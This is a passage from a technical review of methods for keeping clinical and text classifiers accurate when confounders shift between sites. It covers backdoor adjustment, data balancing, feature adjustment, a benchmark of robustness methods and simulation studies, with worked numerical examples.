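| Feature adjustment | Estimates the effect of V on X and removes it from X | Yes |

### How backdoor adjustment differs from ordinary prediction

If a model was trained on X and V but V is unknown for a new case, the developer has to average over its possible values. *CISepsis* (2024), a paper on detecting sepsis early, contrasts two ways to do this:

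Ordinary prediction: P(y | x) = Σ_v P(y | x, v) · P(v | x)

Backdoor adjustment: Σ_v P(y | x, v) · P(v)

Ordinary prediction weights each value of V by how common it is among cases with the same input. Backdoor adjustment weights it by how common it is overall. In the earlier screening example, 20% of patients at the hospital and 80% at the clinic were old, and a positive test meant a 47% risk for the young and a 75% risk for the old. The two averages give these results for a patient who tests positive:

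| Estimate | Weight on the old | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction at the hospital | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Backdoor adjustment with the hospital's age mix | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Backdoor adjustment with the clinic's age mix | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| True risk at the clinic | 0.93 | 0.73 |

With the hospital's age mix, backdoor adjustment is further from the truth than no adjustment. The test is positive for 60% of old patients but 17% of young ones, so patients who test positive are more likely to be old than patients overall. Backdoor adjustment doesn't account for this, so its estimate is too low even with the clinic's age mix. After a negative test, the same calculation is too high, at 10.5% instead of 9.1%.

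A developer who knows the clinic's age mix can do better by using it to calculate P(v | x) with Bayes' rule. Ordinary prediction with these probabilities as weights gives the correct risk.

### Why an estimate of an effect is not a prediction

Backdoor adjustment comes from causal inference, where it is used to estimate the effect of an intervention rather than to make predictions robust. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, defines a backdoor path as one between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. If V blocks all such paths and is not an effect of X, the adjusted average equals P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of Y if someone set X to x.

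*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of chronic kidney disease, which becomes more common with age and affects mortality. To estimate how many deaths the disease causes, researchers have to compare people of the same age. But to predict whether a particular kidney patient will die, a doctor who doesn't know the patient's age should take into account that kidney patients tend to be old.

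In diagnosis, the disease causes the test result, so the arrow Y → X is itself a backdoor path that conditioning on age can't block. The adjusted figure of 53% is therefore not the causal effect of the result, and it isn't the best prediction from the result either. Changing a patient's result to positive would leave their risk at the hospital's overall rate of 18%.

In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, Landeiro and Culotta (2016) applied the formula to text classification because they wanted a classifier that stays accurate when P(Y | V) changes. They did not claim that the formula measured a causal effect, noting that it would be strange to say that using a word causes a person to belong to a class.

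The formula can help with this aim in the spurious family. Suppose the cow classifier receives the location as a separate input and the image shows only the animal. After training, it gives a cow-like shape a 97% chance of being a cow on grass and a 31% chance on sand. The two locations are equally common, so the adjusted estimate is the average, 64%. The classifier then always follows the shape and is right 80% of the time, whatever the location. But its probabilities are too close to 50%, because the true chance that a cow-like shape is a cow is 80%.

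### What happens when X reveals V

If the image does show the background, the formula requires a probability that we can't estimate from the data. For a picture with grass, one of the terms is the chance of a cow given that the location is sandy, but there are no pictures with grass from sandy locations. *TAPB* (2025), a paper on predicting which drugs bind to which proteins, describes a similar obstacle. Each protein has only one confounder category, so a network can compute only one term of the sum for it.

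A fitted model still returns a number for the impossible combination, but that number depends on how the developer trained the model. Suppose a logistic regression codes the background and the location each as +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The two codes are always equal in training, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. Many developers add an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, and a weak L2 penalty splits the sum equally. For a camel-like shape on grass, the model then estimates a 69% chance of a cow if the location is grass and 20% if it is sand. The average is 45%, so the adjusted model correctly predicts a camel.

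This result is sensitive to how many image features reveal the background and to how the developer codes the location. If nine features of the image each revealed the background, the location would receive a tenth of the total effect. The model would follow the background again, and the average would be 64%. If the developer then coded the location as ±10 instead of ±1, a small weight on it would have a large effect, so the penalty would put 92% of the total effect on the location. The average would fall to 37%.

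Landeiro and Culotta deliberately use this mechanism, which they call undertraining. A highly predictive input keeps the weights on related inputs small. If V is gender, for example, the weights on words that men and women use at different rates shrink. Landeiro and Culotta also tested a stronger adjustment in which the input for V had a value of 10 instead of 1. Backdoor adjustment may therefore work on text partly because of the penalty, not only because of the average in the formula.

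### Tests on text

The tasks in the 2016 paper included predicting whether a Twitter user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as V, and whether a film review was positive, with V indicating whether the film was a horror film. The researchers varied the link between V and Y separately in the training and test data. On one dataset, an unadjusted classifier's accuracy fell from 85% to 60% as the training and test links diverged. In one setting, backdoor adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%.

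*Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) extended the tests to six datasets and to several confounders at once. Backdoor adjustment improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points when the shift was very large. On a political task where the shift arose naturally over time, the adjusted classifier was more accurate on average and its accuracy varied less. But adjusting for some confounders lowered accuracy, which Landeiro and Culotta call over-adjustment.

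Errors in recording V weaken the method. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, tested this by deliberately mislabeling V in some training examples. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds. With V recorded correctly, adjustment raised the score from 0.79 to 0.85, but this advantage shrank quickly as errors increased. The model also became less stable, as the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.028 with no errors to 0.062 with 20% errors.

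Errors have this effect because they make V look less closely related to Y than it is. If V has two equally common values and 20% of its records are wrong at random, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.48. The model then puts less weight on V and more on the words that reveal it.

Ding and colleagues applied the method to clinical notes from two sources. Annotators had found drug abuse in 41.1% of the 2,528 notes from pain patients at the University of Washington and in 19.8% of the 1,877 notes from MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients. The difference probably reflects how the researchers chose the notes. In the training data, Ding and colleagues set the rates at 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC. They call the MIMIC rate divided by the Washington rate α, so α was 0.4 in training. They then tested the models at values of α up to 10, keeping the overall rate of drug abuse and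 each source's share of the notes the same as in training.

They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a model finds most of the positive notes with few false alarms. The table shows how much backdoor adjustment changed it for two ways of representing the text:

| Representation of the text | α below 0.4 | α well above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which words occur | −0.01 to −0.02 | +0.02 to +0.04 |
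| Sentence-BERT, a pretrained language model | −0.01 to −0.02 | +0.04 to +0.06 |

The paper doesn't explain why adjustment helps in only one direction, but the definition of α suggests a reason. When α falls below 0.4, Washington notes become even more likely to be positive relative to MIMIC notes. This strengthens the shortcut from training, so a model that uses it predicts better. When α rises, the shortcut weakens and eventually reverses.

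Adjustment improved the Sentence-BERT model more than the word model, but the adjusted Sentence-BERT model was still less robust, as its performance fell more steeply as α rose. With equal numbers of notes from each source, the adjusted scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.93 for Sentence-BERT and from 0.90 to 0.94 for the word model.

### Balancing the training data

Balancing changes the training data instead of the prediction formula. Upsampling repeats examples from rare combinations of V and Y, and downsampling discards examples from common ones. Like the weights of Makar and colleagues, both methods are meant to make V and Y independent.

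In the cow example, downsampling would keep 50 images of each combination, or 200 of the 1,000. Upsampling would keep all 1,000 and use each image of a cow on sand or a camel on grass nine times.

Upsampling discards no data, but a large network can memorize 100 repeated exceptions and still use the background for everything else. After downsampling, the background no longer predicts the label, so using it doesn't help the network fit the training data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* cites earlier work in which downsampling protected small groups in very large models, but giving those groups' examples more weight did not.

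### Adjusting the features

*Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) argues that changing the training data alone is not enough, because even if a model has learned nothing about V, its inputs at deployment still contain the effect of V.

They show this with a linear model. In a simple version of it, X = Y + V + noise. All three terms have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and c is the covariance between V and Y, which can change. A model that predicts bX then has a mean squared error of

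Var(Y) + b² · Var(X) − 2b · Cov(X, Y) = 1 + b² · (3 + 2c) − 2b · (1 + c)

Adjusting the training data changes b, but c remains in the formula, so the error still depends on how V and Y are linked at deployment. Feature adjustment removes this dependence. The developer estimates the effect of V, which here is 1, by regressing X on Y and V in the training data. The developer then subtracts this effect from every input, including those at deployment. The adjusted input is X − V = Y + noise. The best weight on it is 0.5 and the error is 0.5, whatever the value of c.

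The table gives the error of each approach when c is 0.8 in training. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

| Approach | c = 0.8, as in training | c = 0 | c = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X only, no adjustment | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| X and V as inputs | 0.26 | 0.96 | 1.65 |
| Backdoor adjustment | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Balancing | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.02 |
| Feature adjustment in training only | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
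| Feature adjustment in training and deployment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Oracle with X and V | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Only full feature adjustment is stable. For all three values of c, adjusting the training features alone does worse here than making no adjustment. But when V and Y are strongly linked at deployment, in either direction, full feature adjustment has almost twice the oracle's error because it doesn't use the information V carries about Y.

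Balancing solved the problem for the cow classifier because an image contains separate signs of the animal and the background. It does little in this example because X is a single number that mixes Y and V, so no choice of b can separate them. Changing the training data can be enough if, as Makar and colleagues assume, the model can recover the part of X that depends only on Y.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues also compared the methods on data from a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. The task was to detect the disease from features that a neural network had extracted from accelerometer recordings, with age as the confounder. They trained on 2,933 examples and tested on two sets, one with the same link between age and disease as in training and one with the link reversed. They repeated this with 100 splits of the data.

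When the link between age and the outcome reversed, AUC fell least with adjustment of both the training and the test features. It fell more with adjustment of the training features only and with two forms of balancing, and most with no adjustment. Without a shift, every form of adjustment lowered the AUC because age had helped predict the outcome.

The method requires knowing V for each new case, and the effects of V and Y on X must be stable. It also requires a model of how V affects X, and the researchers used a linear one. If V causes Y and is available at deployment, it is better to give V to the model as an input, because feature adjustment would discard what V indicates about Y, such as what a patient's age indicates about the risk of disease.

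### A benchmark of 18 methods

*DeconDTN-Toolkit*, from May 2026, compares many of these methods under the same conditions. Its graph is X ← V → Y, where V is usually the source of a text, such as a hospital. The researchers call a change in P(Y | V) provenance shift. They use the logarithm to base 10 of α, and in their notation

log α = log [P(Y=1 | V=1) / P(Y=1 | V=0)]

Each class and each source makes up half of the data throughout. In training, log α is −0.6, a ratio of about 1 to 4, so 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other are positive. In the main test, log α is +0.6, which swaps these rates. V is available in training but not in the test.

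The three main tasks were detecting drug abuse in the notes that Ding and colleagues used, predicting death in hospital from clinical notes, and detecting hate speech. For the hospital task, V was whether the patient was admitted through the emergency room. For hate speech, V was whether a text was synthetic or came from a white supremacist forum. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on data with the same shortcut as the training data, whereas the IRM tests in the previous section used the shifted data for this choice.

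The table shows worst-group accuracy after the reversal, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

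Balancing did best on average, even though downsampling keeps only 40% of the training examples in this design. LISA came second. It blends pairs of examples that have the same label but different sources, or the same source but different labels. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* cites a 2024 study suggesting that LISA's gains may come from the balancing that this pairing produces.

The differences were larger on three other datasets, where V was sex, genre or the mention of Black people. Average worst-group accuracy was 0.38 for ERM, 0.42 for IRM, 0.56 for upsampling, 0.60 for LISA and 0.62 for downsampling.

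These results don't rule out invariance training in general. The benchmark applies the MMD penalty without weights and without separating the classes, so the penalty also discourages the model from using legitimate evidence, as in the unweighted cow data. However, an adversarial method that does take the class into account scored only 0.56. IRM was also at a disadvantage because it treated the two sources as environments and their class proportions differed, which is a problem described in the previous section.

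Balancing left much of the problem unsolved. On the hospital task, the best methods classified only 47% of the worst group correctly, worse than random guessing.

Another measure in the appendix shows more precisely what balancing improves. The researchers calculated the area under the precision-recall curve for all the texts together and also separately for each source:

| Method | Main datasets, together | Main datasets, by source | Further datasets, together | Further datasets, by source |
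|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Upsampling | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Downsampling | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Ordinary training ranked texts from the same source about as well as downsampling did. Its main weakness was comparing texts from different sources, which suggests that the shortcut mostly raises or lowers all of a source's scores together. If developers know each text's source at deployment and have some labeled examples from deployment, setting a separate threshold for each source might recover much of the lost accuracy, though the benchmark didn't test this.

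### The missing row for backdoor adjustment

The toolkit includes backdoor adjustment, but the main results table doesn't. The researchers explain in the appendix that the method was not designed for networks trained from end to end and that it did worse than the others. They give its worst-group accuracy after the reversal on five of the six datasets:

| Dataset | Backdoor adjustment | ERM |
|---|---|---|
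| Drug abuse | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Hate speech | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Death in hospital, with sex as V | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Hateful comments | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Backdoor adjustment did worse than ERM on three datasets and slightly worse on average, at 0.43 compared with 0.50. But the comparison gives ERM an advantage, because backdoor adjustment used default settings, while the ERM scores match those in the main tables, for which the researchers tried 16 combinations of settings.

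The largest loss was on the drug abuse notes, where Ding and colleagues had found a benefit. They had kept the text representation fixed and trained only a penalized logistic regression, so the input for V could absorb some of the weight on related words. Fine-tuning BERT can change its representation in ways that make the source easier to detect, and the method does not prevent this. This explanation for the different results is plausible but unproven, because the two tests also used different measures and shifts.

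*DeconDTN-Toolkit* nevertheless suggests backdoor adjustment as an option for models that are sensitive to the shift. The evidence supports adjustment for simple classifiers on fixed features but favors balancing for fine-tuned networks.

### Confounders with rare or continuous values

The benchmark covers only a binary V. If V has many categories, some combinations of V and Y will be rare, and downsampling has to cut every combination to the size of the rarest. Suppose 10,000 clinical notes come from 20 hospitals, and one hospital has only five positive notes. Downsampling all 40 combinations to five notes each would leave 200 notes. Upsampling would keep the other notes but repeat the same five positive ones many times. Adjusting for several confounders at once causes the same problem, as it does for weighting.

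Backdoor adjustment discards no data, but it needs a reliable estimate of P(Y | X, v) for every value of V. If a hospital has only five positive notes, the model has to rely on patterns from other hospitals. A simple logistic regression does this by assuming that each word has the same effect at every hospital.

Continuous confounders such as age or pollution don't form groups that a developer can balance. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes their removal as an open question. A developer can divide them into bands, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did when they sorted patients into young, middle-aged and senior. But ill seniors may be older than healthy seniors, so a model can still use age within the band. Narrower bands reduce this problem but bring back rare combinations.

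Feature adjustment handles continuous values more naturally, since the developer can subtract a fixed amount for each year of age. This removes the effect of age completely only if the model of that effect is right. If an ECG changes faster after 70 than before, subtracting the same amount for every year leaves some of the effect in the data.

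## What do simulations show when the predictors face the same shifts?

Blaas and colleagues (2024) used simulated patients to compare several responses under the same shifts. The disease Y and the covariate V are both binary, and the input X is a single number, normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a mean that depends on Y and V. This model is simple enough to calculate P(Y | X) and P(Y | X, V) exactly, so training errors don't affect the comparison.

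Blaas and colleagues tested these two source predictors, the oracle version of each, and an invariant predictor that they trained with the method of Makar and colleagues. They did not include backdoor adjustment. They varied the strength of the shift and measured AUC and accuracy on 65,536 target patients each time, which keeps the standard error of the accuracy below 0.2 percentage points. The paper states these parameters for its three scenarios:

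| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between V and Y | Causal | Causal | Spurious |
| Mean of X, healthy, V = 0 | −1 | −1 | −3.4 |
| Mean of X, ill, V = 0 | 1 | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Mean of X, healthy, V = 1 | 3 | 0.07 | −1.7 |
| Mean of X, ill, V = 1 | −3 | 1.38 | 0 |
| Disease rate | 80% if V = 0, 90% if V = 1 | 85% if V = 0, 30% if V = 1 | 22% overall |
| Source distribution | V = 1 in 40% of patients | V = 1 in 50% or 10% | V equals Y in 20% of patients |

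### Scenario 1: V reverses the meaning of X

A high value of X is a sign of disease when V = 0 and of health when V = 1. A model that doesn't receive V can't distinguish the two cases, so its predictions depend on how common V = 1 was in training.

Consider a patient with X = 3. This value is two standard deviations above the mean for ill patients with V = 0, where the normal density is 0.054. It is exactly the mean for healthy patients with V = 1, where the density is 0.399. The other two groups almost never produce such a value. In the source distribution, ill patients with V = 0 make up 48% of the population and healthy patients with V = 1 make up 4%, so the source model without V estimates

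P_s(Y = 1 | X = 3) = 0.48 · 0.054 / (0.48 · 0.054 + 0.04 · 0.399) = 0.62

If V = 1 in 90% of target patients, these shares become 8% and 9%, and the correct probability falls to 0.11. The source model would still classify the patient as ill. A model that receives V gives a probability above 0.99 if V = 0 and close to zero if V = 1. Neither probability depends on the share of patients with V = 1, as the earlier proof for the causal family implies.

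In the simulation, the source predictor with V matched its oracle at every strength of shift. Without V, its AUC and accuracy fell further below the oracle's as the shift grew. Blaas and colleagues report that it did worse than a random predictor when more than 80% of patients had V = 1. The invariant predictor wasn't robust either and didn't consistently beat the model without V.

The predictors with V also became more accurate as V = 1 became more common, because ill and healthy patients are easier to tell apart when V = 1. Their means are then six standard deviations apart, compared with two when V = 0.

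### Scenario 2: V makes little difference

In the second scenario, all the predictors, including the invariant one, stayed close to the best possible performance at every shift. Blaas and colleagues explain that Y affects X much more strongly than V affects Y, so V adds little information beyond X. They conclude that including V is still safe in the causal family, because it doesn't reduce performance even when it isn't needed.

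The paper gives the proportion of source patients with V = 1 as 50% in the text but 10% in the figure captions.

### Do the stated parameters produce these results?

The disease rates are a more serious problem because they don't fit the reported results. The paper gives the probability of being healthy when V = 0 as 0.2 in the first scenario and 0.15 in the second, which means disease rates of 80% and 85%. In the second scenario, for example, V would strongly influence Y, since the disease rate would fall from 85% when V = 0 to 30% when V = 1.

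The results do fit if 0.2 and 0.15 are instead the probabilities of being ill. The table gives the accuracy calculated from each version when V = 1 in 90% of target patients. For the second scenario, it uses the 10% source share given in the captions.

| Predictor | Scenario 1, rates as stated | Scenario 1, rates reversed | Scenario 2, rates as stated | Scenario 2, rates reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
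| Source model without V | 91% | 79% | 48% | 78% |
| Oracle without V | 95% | 92% | 75% | 79% |
| Source model with V | 99% | 99% | 80% | 80% |
| Always the more common outcome | 89% | 83% | 65% | 72% |

In the first scenario, the model without V never does worse than a constant guess with the stated rates, but with the reversed rates it does worse when more than about 84% of patients have V = 1. In the second scenario, it is 27 percentage points worse than the oracle with the stated rates and only 1.4 points worse with the reversed rates. The paper therefore probably mislabels the two rates.

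Neither inconsistency changes the main conclusions. With the reversed rates and a source share of 50%, the gap in the second scenario would be only 0.2 points. The patient with X = 3 would have an estimated risk of 0.29 instead of 0.62, and a true risk at the target of 0.03 instead of 0.11. In every version, the model with V matches its oracle exactly, because the proof doesn't depend on the rates.

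### Scenario 3: V and Y are spuriously related

In the third scenario, 22% of patients are ill in every distribution, but the link between V and Y changes. V equals Y in only 20% of source patients, so most ill patients have V = 0 and most healthy ones have V = 1. If the link reverses so that V equals Y in 90% of patients, the parameters give these accuracies:

| Predictor | Source | After the reversal |
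|---|---|---|
| Source model without V | 83% | 90% |
| Oracle without V | 83% | 94% |
| Source model with V | 94% | 79% |
| Oracle with V | 94% | 94% |
| Always "healthy" | 78% | 78% |

Neither source model is robust. Including V raises accuracy by 11 points before the shift but lowers it by 11 points afterwards, when the model with V is barely better than one that predicts that everyone is healthy. The model without V becomes more accurate after the shift because the task gets easier, but its accuracy is still 4 points lower than it could be.

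Blaas and colleagues note that in the spurious family, the source model with V can do better or worse than the one without it, depending on the parameters and the size of the shift. They found the invariant predictor slightly more robust than the source model without V.

The AUC doesn't show the loss in the model without V. In the second and third scenarios, both groups of ill patients have a higher mean X than both groups of healthy patients. The risk therefore always rises with X, and a correct model without V ranks patients in the same order whatever the distribution of V. The source model and its oracle have the same AUC, so the loss comes entirely from a badly placed cutoff.

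### Why did invariance help so little?

The third scenario has the spurious shift that Makar and colleagues designed their method for. But X is a single number that mixes the effects of Y and V, so it has no separate part that the method could recover.

The weights alone can still improve the cutoff. They make V and Y independent in the source data, which lowers the cutoff for calling a patient ill from −0.23 to −0.34. The lower cutoff raises accuracy after the reversal from 90.0% to 90.8%, which is consistent with the slight advantage Blaas and colleagues report.

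An earlier simulation shows how much more invariance can achieve when the input has a usable part. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), X consists of two numbers. One is Y − V plus a lot of noise, and the other is Y + V plus very little noise. Adding the two cancels V and leaves only Y and noise. The training data had 10,000 cases, and the link between V and Y reversed in the test:

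| Method | Accuracy on the source | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84% | 39% |
| Either of the paper's two invariance methods | 71% | 58% |
| Best linear combination free of V | – | 62% |

Invariance raised accuracy by 19 points after the reversal but lowered it by 13 points on the source. Here too, though, the researchers designed the data so that V could cancel out exactly. Together, the two simulations suggest that the benefit of invariance depends on how well the input separates the effects of Y and V.

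### How the researchers tuned the invariant predictor

Blaas and colleagues trained the invariant predictor for 1,024 steps with the AdamW optimizer, though most runs stopped improving after about 150. Each step used 16,384 newly simulated patients, or about 17 million in total. They tried 2,048 random combinations of learning rate and penalty strength and kept the one with the best accuracy over the whole range of target shifts. They report the average of 100 runs with these settings.

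Like the selection in the earlier IRM tests, this uses labeled target data that a developer wouldn't have. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from body sensors, considers this kind of selection an invalid way to compare methods because it leaks information about the test into the choice of model. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (September 2026) measured a related effect by using either source or target data to choose among versions of a model saved during training. With three robustness techniques combined, selection on source data captured only about 53% of the available gain in one setting and 26% in another.

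Blaas and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the invariant predictor the most favorable conditions, with settings chosen for the target. This strengthens their argument in the causal scenarios, since the predictor still wasn't robust in the first scenario. It makes the result in the spurious scenario less certain, because the invariant predictor only slightly outperformed a closed-form model with nothing to tune, and might not have done so with settings chosen on source data.

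Only the invariant predictor had been trained, which could have made the comparison unfair, so the two standard source predictors were also trained. The trained versions performed almost the same as the exact formulas. The largest difference was for the model with V in the spurious scenario, where the trained model did slightly better than the formula at extreme shifts, probably because it hadn't fully learned the misleading link.

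### What one setting per scenario can show

The first scenario shows that leaving out V can be disastrous in the causal family, and the second shows that it can be harmless. Because each scenario uses a single set of parameters, neither indicates which outcome is more common among real diagnostic tests. The reversal in the first scenario is also extreme, since few medical measurements point to disease in one group of patients and to health in another.

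*Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns that researchers can make almost any method look superior in a simulation study by choosing how to generate the data and which results to report. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) adds that researchers may implement competing methods less well than their own, and proposes neutral collections of simulations that grow over time. Blaas and colleagues had less reason to favor one method, because they were illustrating existing theory and not promoting a new algorithm, but they did choose parameters to show particular behaviors.

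A more informative design varies the parameters systematically. For example, *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* varies six factors one at a time, including the number of observations per environment and the size of the largest shift in training.

In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) calculates the exact boundary between success and failure for a simple classifier with two binary clues, one stable and one a shortcut, that err independently of each other. Li proves that logistic regression with an L2 penalty follows the shortcut whenever the shortcut is right more often than the stable clue in training. Following the shortcut lowers accuracy at deployment only if the shortcut is then right less often than the stable clue. If the shortcut is right less than half of the time at deployment, the classifier does worse than chance.

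Li gives an example with a stable clue that is right 77.5% of the time and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time in training. As the training sample grows, the classifier's error approaches 65% if the shortcut is right 35% of the time at deployment. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the error approaches 15%, which is better than the 22.5% from using the stable clue. So the same trained model can fail in one deployment and do well in another, and we can't tell from the training data which will happen.

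A larger sample makes this classifier more likely to adopt the shortcut. By Li's formula, a learner that picks whichever clue did better in the sample will pick the shortcut at least 14% of the time with 20 examples and at least 99% of the time with 600. Li ran the simulation 1,400 times at each of 15 sample sizes, so the results show how often the learner picks the shortcut.

Blaas and colleagues also don't report calibration, although the patient with X = 3 shows how wrong a probability can become. *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* (2023) measured calibration in simulated new settings with different distributions of age, a gene variant and the protein tau. Under these shifts, models that used only direct causes of cognitive impairment stayed calibrated, while models that used its consequences became less calibrated. This held for four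 types of model, but only if the model was well calibrated to begin with.

### Mixed shifts

Each of the three scenarios changes only one thing, but a real clinic might have both older patients and a different disease rate at each age. In that case, the guarantee for the model with V no longer holds, because P(Y | V) changes.

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025) simulated such cases in *A generalized approach to label shift*, using five covariates and an X with ten normally distributed components. In the source data, 5% of cases were positive regardless of the covariates. In the target data, they varied the overall positive rate from 5% to 80% and changed how strongly the chance of being positive depended on the covariates. The source model received all the covariates, but its probabilities were far from correct when the link between the covariates and the outcome changed, and more training data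 did not help.

They also show how to correct the model. As long as P(X | Y, V) stays fixed, the target probability follows from the source probability:

P_t(y | x, v) ∝ P_s(y | x, v) · P_t(y | v) / P_s(y | v)

The right-hand side needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula covers both families of shift, but in the causal family the last fraction equals 1, so the source model needs no correction. In the third scenario of Blaas and colleagues, the correction multiplies the odds of disease by 36 when V = 1 and divides them by 36 when V = 0. This turns the source model that uses V into the oracle and raises its accuracy after the reversal from 79% to 94%.

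The developer doesn't have the outcomes needed to calculate P_t(y | v), so Teisseyre and Mielniczuk estimate it from unlabeled target cases. Their procedure uses the current estimate to predict the missing outcomes, updates the estimate with those predictions, and repeats. Whenever the link between V and Y changed in the simulations, the procedure clearly beat methods that correct only for a change in the overall disease rate. However, the simulated data closely matched the form of their model, which gave the procedure an advantage.

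Other simulations used resampled patient records from MIMIC. In one test, 5% of both younger and older patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in the source data, but 75% of older patients had it in the target data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among ill and healthy patients, was 0.51 without correction, 0.63 with the better of two label shift corrections, and 0.80 with the new method.

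*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a similar correction that estimates the joint distribution of Y and V from unlabeled target inputs. The correction outperformed invariance methods and ordinary training on several image and text datasets, including chest X-rays. Developers can use these corrections instead of invariance if they can collect unlabeled data from the new site before they rely on the model.

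A shift can also change the input itself. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests a method on data where the shortcut reverses and the features become noisier at the same time. In the hardest setting, the shortcut matched the label in 90% and 99.9% of cases in the two training environments but at most 20% in the tests, and the noise variance rose from at most 0.2 to at least 2. The method, which combines an IRM-like penalty with extra weight on difficult examples, had a worst-group accuracy of 68.4% in the hardest setting and 73.6% in the easiest.

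Using the same weights in both the prediction loss and the penalty worked 3 to 8 points better than using them in the prediction loss alone, but these are averages over only three runs. The comparison also has no oracle, so we can't tell how much of the 5-point drop between the easiest and hardest settings was avoidable and how much came from the extra noise.

### Small samples

The exact predictors of Blaas and colleagues correspond to unlimited training data, and even the predictors they trained used data from millions of patients. A hospital may have only a few thousand records, and a new clinic may have a few dozen with known outcomes.

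*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a few labeled target cases can guide the choice of inputs. Suppose a developer wants to predict skin cancer but is unsure whether the link between the disease and one symptom has changed. They can use plentiful source data to train one model on the causes of the disease alone and another on the causes and the symptom, then compare the two models on the labeled target cases.

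For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that whether the developer can benefit from this depends on how much the models' target errors differ. With n target cases, a careful procedure needs a difference on the order of 1/n, while simple cross-validation may need 1/√n. Ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.1 for 100 cases. If the difference is below the 1/n threshold, no method can reliably identify the better model, but choosing the wrong one then adds little error. Larger shifts tend to produce larger differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

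### Missing overlap and a mismeasured covariate

The guarantee for the model with V covers only values of V that occur in the source data. In the first scenario, for example, if every source patient had V = 0, a model that applied the same rule to everyone would misdiagnose more than 99% of patients with V = 1.

Later work has begun to simulate this problem. In one test, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) removes all outcome labels from one region of the source distribution. In another, it moves target cases into a region with few source cases. Both tests measure how accurately one can estimate a model's error on the target, but they don't compare models with and without V.

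Errors in V can be almost as harmful. If the source records are correct but the clinic in the first scenario records the wrong V for a random 10% of patients, the model applies the wrong rule to those patients. When V = 1 in 90% of patients, its accuracy falls from 99% to 89% with either version of the disease rates.

If the source records contain the same errors, the model can learn to give V less weight, but it is no longer stable. When V = 1 in 40% of patients, 86% of those recorded as V = 1 really have that value, and when V = 1 in 90% of patients, 99% do. The reliability of a recorded value therefore changes with the patient mix, even though the clinic's error rate stays the same.

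In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) used formulas and simulations to study clinical models whose inputs are measured differently at a new site, for example with another manufacturer's test. A 2022 follow-up, *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, simulated a single input with more measurement error in clinical use than in the validation study. It found that this difference can substantially affect performance, and proposed that researchers estimate the effect before a model goes into use. Such an analysis would naturally extend the simulations of Blaas and colleagues, which treat V as perfectly recorded at both sites.

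## What if the confounder was never recorded?

Giving V to the model, weighting by V and adjusting for V all require data on V, but medical records rarely contain every cause of a disease. In an earlier example, a model that received age but not smoking status underestimated the risk of old patients at a clinic with more smokers, although smoking was equally harmful at both sites.

If the outcome Y depends on an input X and an unrecorded cause U, a model that receives only X has to average over U:

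P_e(y | x) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) · P_e(u | x)

The outcome mechanism, P(y | x, u), is the same in every environment e, but P_e(u | x) may vary, so even a predictor that uses only the recorded causes of Y can fail at a new site.

Developers can't condition on an unrecorded confounder U, but they may have a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about it. For example, laboratory measurements are proxies for a patient's underlying physiological state. A proxy need not affect the outcome, and its relationship to U can change, such as when a laboratory adopts new methods.

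### When does a proxy help?

Zuo and Wang, in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work this out for a linear model:

Y = U + X + noise

V = U − X + noise

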